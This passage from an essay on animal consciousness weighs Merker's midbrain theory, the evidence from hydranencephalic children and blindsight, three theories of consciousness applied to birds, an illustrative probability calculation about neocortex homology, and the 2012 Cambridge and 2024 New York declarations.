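The human evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cerebral hemispheres are destroyed before birth, often by a stroke, and replaced by fluid. Doctors routinely class these children as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. Merker joined an internet group for their families, read more than 26,000 messages, and spent a week with five of the children, aged 10 months to 5 years. He saw them smile, laugh, fuss and cry in response to what was happening around them. They reacted differently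 to familiar people and preferred certain toys and tunes, and some could turn on a toy with a switch. Alan Shewmon and colleagues had earlier examined four such children in good conditions and judged all four to be conscious.

Many of the children keep some scraps of cortex, which might explain their behaviour. Merker thinks this unlikely because the scraps are often in the visual part of the cortex and rarely in the auditory part, yet the children generally hear better than they see. Their hearing is consistent with an intact brainstem, and their poor sight with damage to the optic nerve.

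#### Objections to the midbrain

Watkins and Rees, in a commentary on Merker, accept that the children respond to their surroundings but deny that this shows consciousness. They argue that nearly any animal with a central nervous system does this, and that many of the children's behaviours could be reflexes. They also doubt that anyone knows how much working cortex each child had. Merker agrees that responding is not the same as experiencing. He relies on the fact that the children are human, that doctors use the same signs to judge whether other brain-damaged patients are conscious, and that with those signs doctors miss consciousness more often than they wrongly detect it.

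A second group of objections concerns vision. People with damage to the primary visual cortex can respond to things they say they cannot see, and the colliculus can be active when they do. *Collicular vision guides nonconscious behavior* (2010) reports that without that cortex, the colliculus is essential for turning unseen signals into action. So activity in the colliculus is not enough for conscious sight, at least in an adult who used to see with the cortex. Watkins and Rees also doubt that this activity is necessary. The colliculus receives no direct signals from the eye's short-wave ("blue") cones, yet people easily see stimuli that excite only those cones. People with damage to the colliculus on both sides remain aware of what they see.

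Merker answers with the most studied of these patients, known as GY. For years GY said that he was aware of "something" in his blind area but that it was not like seeing. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth then showed him artificial displays in the healthy part of his visual field and asked him to find one that matched what he experienced in his blind area, and he chose one that was clearly visual. Merker concludes that verbal reports can mislead and that losing the primary visual cortex does not abolish visual experience. The result weakens the claim that the colliculus works only unconsciously, but it supports Merker's own theory less than he suggests. GY still had the rest of his cortex, so his case doesn't show the colliculus producing experience by itself.

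Coenen (2007) proposes as a compromise that the midbrain is crucial for being awake, while experience and perception seem to need the cortex and thalamus together. This fits most of the evidence from adults. The children would be evidence against it if their smiling at a familiar tune is a sign that they enjoy it. Philosophy of Brains' *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* suggests checking whether the children's sleep alternates between phases like REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, and other phases. That would be weak evidence of experience, since the brainstem can generate much of the REM state without a cortex.

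Merker holds that no behaviour can conclusively distinguish a conscious animal from an unconscious one, and that what matters is whether the animal has a working mechanism of consciousness. He may be right, but then a match in the midbrain is only as persuasive as the theory that places the mechanism there. In 2016 he criticised Key for an ["exclusively corticocentric view of consciousness"](#).

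Merker's own theory runs the opposite risk, because it gives the midbrain a role in experience that researchers have not yet observed it performing alone in anyone able to report the experience.

### What three theories of consciousness require

Researchers can start from a theory of how brains produce experience, rather than from a particular structure, and ask whether a bird's brain meets the theory's conditions. Maldarelli and Güntürkün do this for three leading theories.

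| Theory | What experience requires | What birds have | What nobody has tested in birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace | Specialised areas, and a core of hubs that broadcasts information to all of them | Hubs with the right connections, including the NCL | Whether activity spreads across the brain when a bird reports a stimulus |
| Recurrent processing | Signals that return from later stages of a sensory pathway to earlier ones | Connections in both directions | Whether blocking the return signals removes the percept |
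| Integrated information | Parts that affect one another so strongly that the whole does more than the parts separately | Columns in sensory areas, with links between them | The amount of integration |

In the workspace theory, most processing is local and unconscious. A visual area can analyse a painting without the person being aware of it. If the signal becomes strong enough, it reaches the hubs, which suddenly spread it through the whole network. This is called ignition. The information is then available for speech, memory and decisions, and the person is conscious of it. In pigeons, the map of forebrain connections has five main hubs, densely linked to one another and to the specialised areas. They include the NCL and two parts of the arcopallium.

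Maldarelli and Güntürkün conclude that birds largely meet the requirements of this theory. The anatomy fits, but it shows only that a broadcast could happen, and the recordings from crows come from a single hub. Maldarelli and Güntürkün acknowledge that the crow's "no" neurons are also hard to explain with the theory, because there seems to be no incoming signal to ignite anything when the screen stays black.

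Recurrent processing theory requires less for experience. According to the theory, when light reaches the eye, a first wave of activity passes up through the visual areas without any experience, which begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. An exchange within the sensory areas is enough for the animal to see, but it can remember and report what it sees only if the exchange extends to the prefrontal areas. Birds have the return connections, and Maldarelli and Güntürkün think birds meet this theory's conditions too. Proving this would require switching off the return signals, perhaps with light-sensitive proteins that let researchers silence chosen neurons, and checking whether the bird stops reporting the stimulus, though this test would still miss any seeing that the bird cannot report.

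Integrated information theory measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi), which is high when a system's parts constrain one another in ways that separate parts could not. The cerebellum scores low despite its enormous number of neurons, because it consists of modules that hardly interact. Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain, so researchers instead send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the electrical response is. They have compared this complexity during sleep and waking in rats and mice, and Maldarelli and Güntürkün recommend doing the same in birds. Supporters of the theory also point to a honeycomb of tiny columns in layer 5 of the mouse cortex as a suitable structure. No one has found a similar honeycomb in birds, or shown that the one in mice has anything to do with consciousness.

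Ancestry plays no part in any of the three theories. A workspace that evolved separately in birds would count just as much as an inherited one, so it doesn't matter here that the sensory circuits of birds and mammals may be convergent. This is a clear advantage over arguing from homology, but it has a drawback. Researchers built these theories on data from humans and other primates, and it is hard to know which details are essential. If a workspace is any network with hubs, a roundworm comes close to having one. If it needs a granular prefrontal cortex, many specialists would say that a mouse has none. Birds qualify under a description somewhere between the two, and the people who chose that description already knew about birds.

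Homology still has some value because homologous structures tend to share many features, including ones nobody has thought to list, whereas analogous structures may share only the features their common task requires. Scientists don't know which features matter for experience, so a mouse's cortex is more likely than a crow's NCL to share the relevant ones with human cortex.

Ancestry is also evidence about which other animals have experience. If birds and mammals inherited a workspace from their common ancestor, turtles and lizards probably inherited it too, unless they lost it. If birds and mammals evolved it separately, experience in crows is little evidence of experience in turtles. Maldarelli and Güntürkün mention a proposal by Oryan Zacks and Eva Jablonka that the homologue of the hippocampus served as the workspace in early vertebrates, and that other regions later took over in mammals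 and birds. On that account, the function is old, although the structures that now perform it are not homologous.

### How much a match should change the odds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the homology dispute. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.3 to the view that experience needs a homologue of the neocortex. If the view is wrong, they put the probability that birds have experience at 0.8, based on the birds' behaviour and brain organisation. If the view is right and birds have the homologue, they put that probability at 0.9.

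Without a homologue, only the second view leaves room for experience in birds:

0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

With a homologue, both views do:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.83

Settling the dispute would therefore move this person by 0.27. The size of the move depends on the first number, which I will call *q* here for short:

| Probability that experience needs a neocortex homologue (*q*) | Birds have no homologue | Birds have one | Difference |
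|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The difference is always 0.9 × *q*, so a century of argument about the DVR hardly matters to someone who doubts that a neocortex is necessary for experience, but decides nearly everything for someone convinced that it is. Staining and tracing experiments in birds can't change *q*, which depends on evidence about what produces experience, such as studies of patients with brain damage.

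The phrase "a homologue of the neocortex" is also ambiguous. If it means a matching region, birds already meet the strict view's requirement, whatever the DVR turns out to be, because nearly everyone agrees that the hyperpallium matches the neocortex as a region. If it means the same circuit or the same types of neuron, it is much less certain that birds qualify. Assuming an even chance that they do, the total is 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.70.

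For simplicity, the calculation keeps the 0.8 fixed, but a homologue might raise that figure slightly too, because homologous structures tend to share unlisted features.

### Declarations, and a proposal to start from abilities

In July 2012 a group of neuroscientists signed the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness. They stated that lacking a neocortex does not seem to prevent an animal from having emotional states, and that all mammals and birds, and some other animals such as octopuses, have the neurological substrates that generate consciousness. They argued partly from homology, pointing to emotional circuits below the cortex that humans share with other animals. But they also called birds a striking case of parallel evolution, and an octopus has no homologue of any particular region of the human forebrain. The declaration therefore mixes an argument from homology with one from parallel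 evolution, and it presents the human substrates of consciousness as better understood than they were.

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which the philosophers Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo launched in April 2024, does not mention any brain structure. Its signatories see strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. Most of the supporting examples are about behaviour, such as bumblebees rolling balls for no reward. The claims are weaker than those of the 2012 Cambridge Declaration but cover more animals, and they do not depend on any particular view of the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR).

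Birch had already proposed a method that avoids matching brains. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (*Noûs*), he assumes only that perceiving something consciously makes certain abilities easier than perceiving it unconsciously. Researchers would identify those abilities in humans, who can report what they experienced, and then look for them in animals. Candidates include trace conditioning (learning to link two events separated by a gap in time), quickly reversing a learned rule, and linking information from different senses.

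Trace conditioning shows how the method would work. Shriver cites a 1998 experiment in which Robert Clark and Larry Squire found that people learned to link a signal with a later event across a gap only if they were aware of the connection. When the signal and the event overlapped, people learned without awareness. A single ability could have some other explanation, so Birch looks for a cluster of abilities that appear together when a stimulus is easy to perceive and disappear together when it is too brief or faint. In an animal, that pattern would resemble the difference between conscious and unconscious perception in people. Ben-Haim and colleagues used similar reasoning in their macaque experiment.

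The method assumes that experience is linked to the same abilities in bees or trout as in people, instead of assuming that a homologue keeps its function. Critics can doubt this too, and Key's examples of unconscious learning suggest that the link is imperfect even in humans. The method's advantage is that experimenters can test a trout without first agreeing on what its pallium corresponds to. A trout that failed the test might still feel pain, because the method doesn't show that an animal must be able to learn across a gap in time to feel pain.
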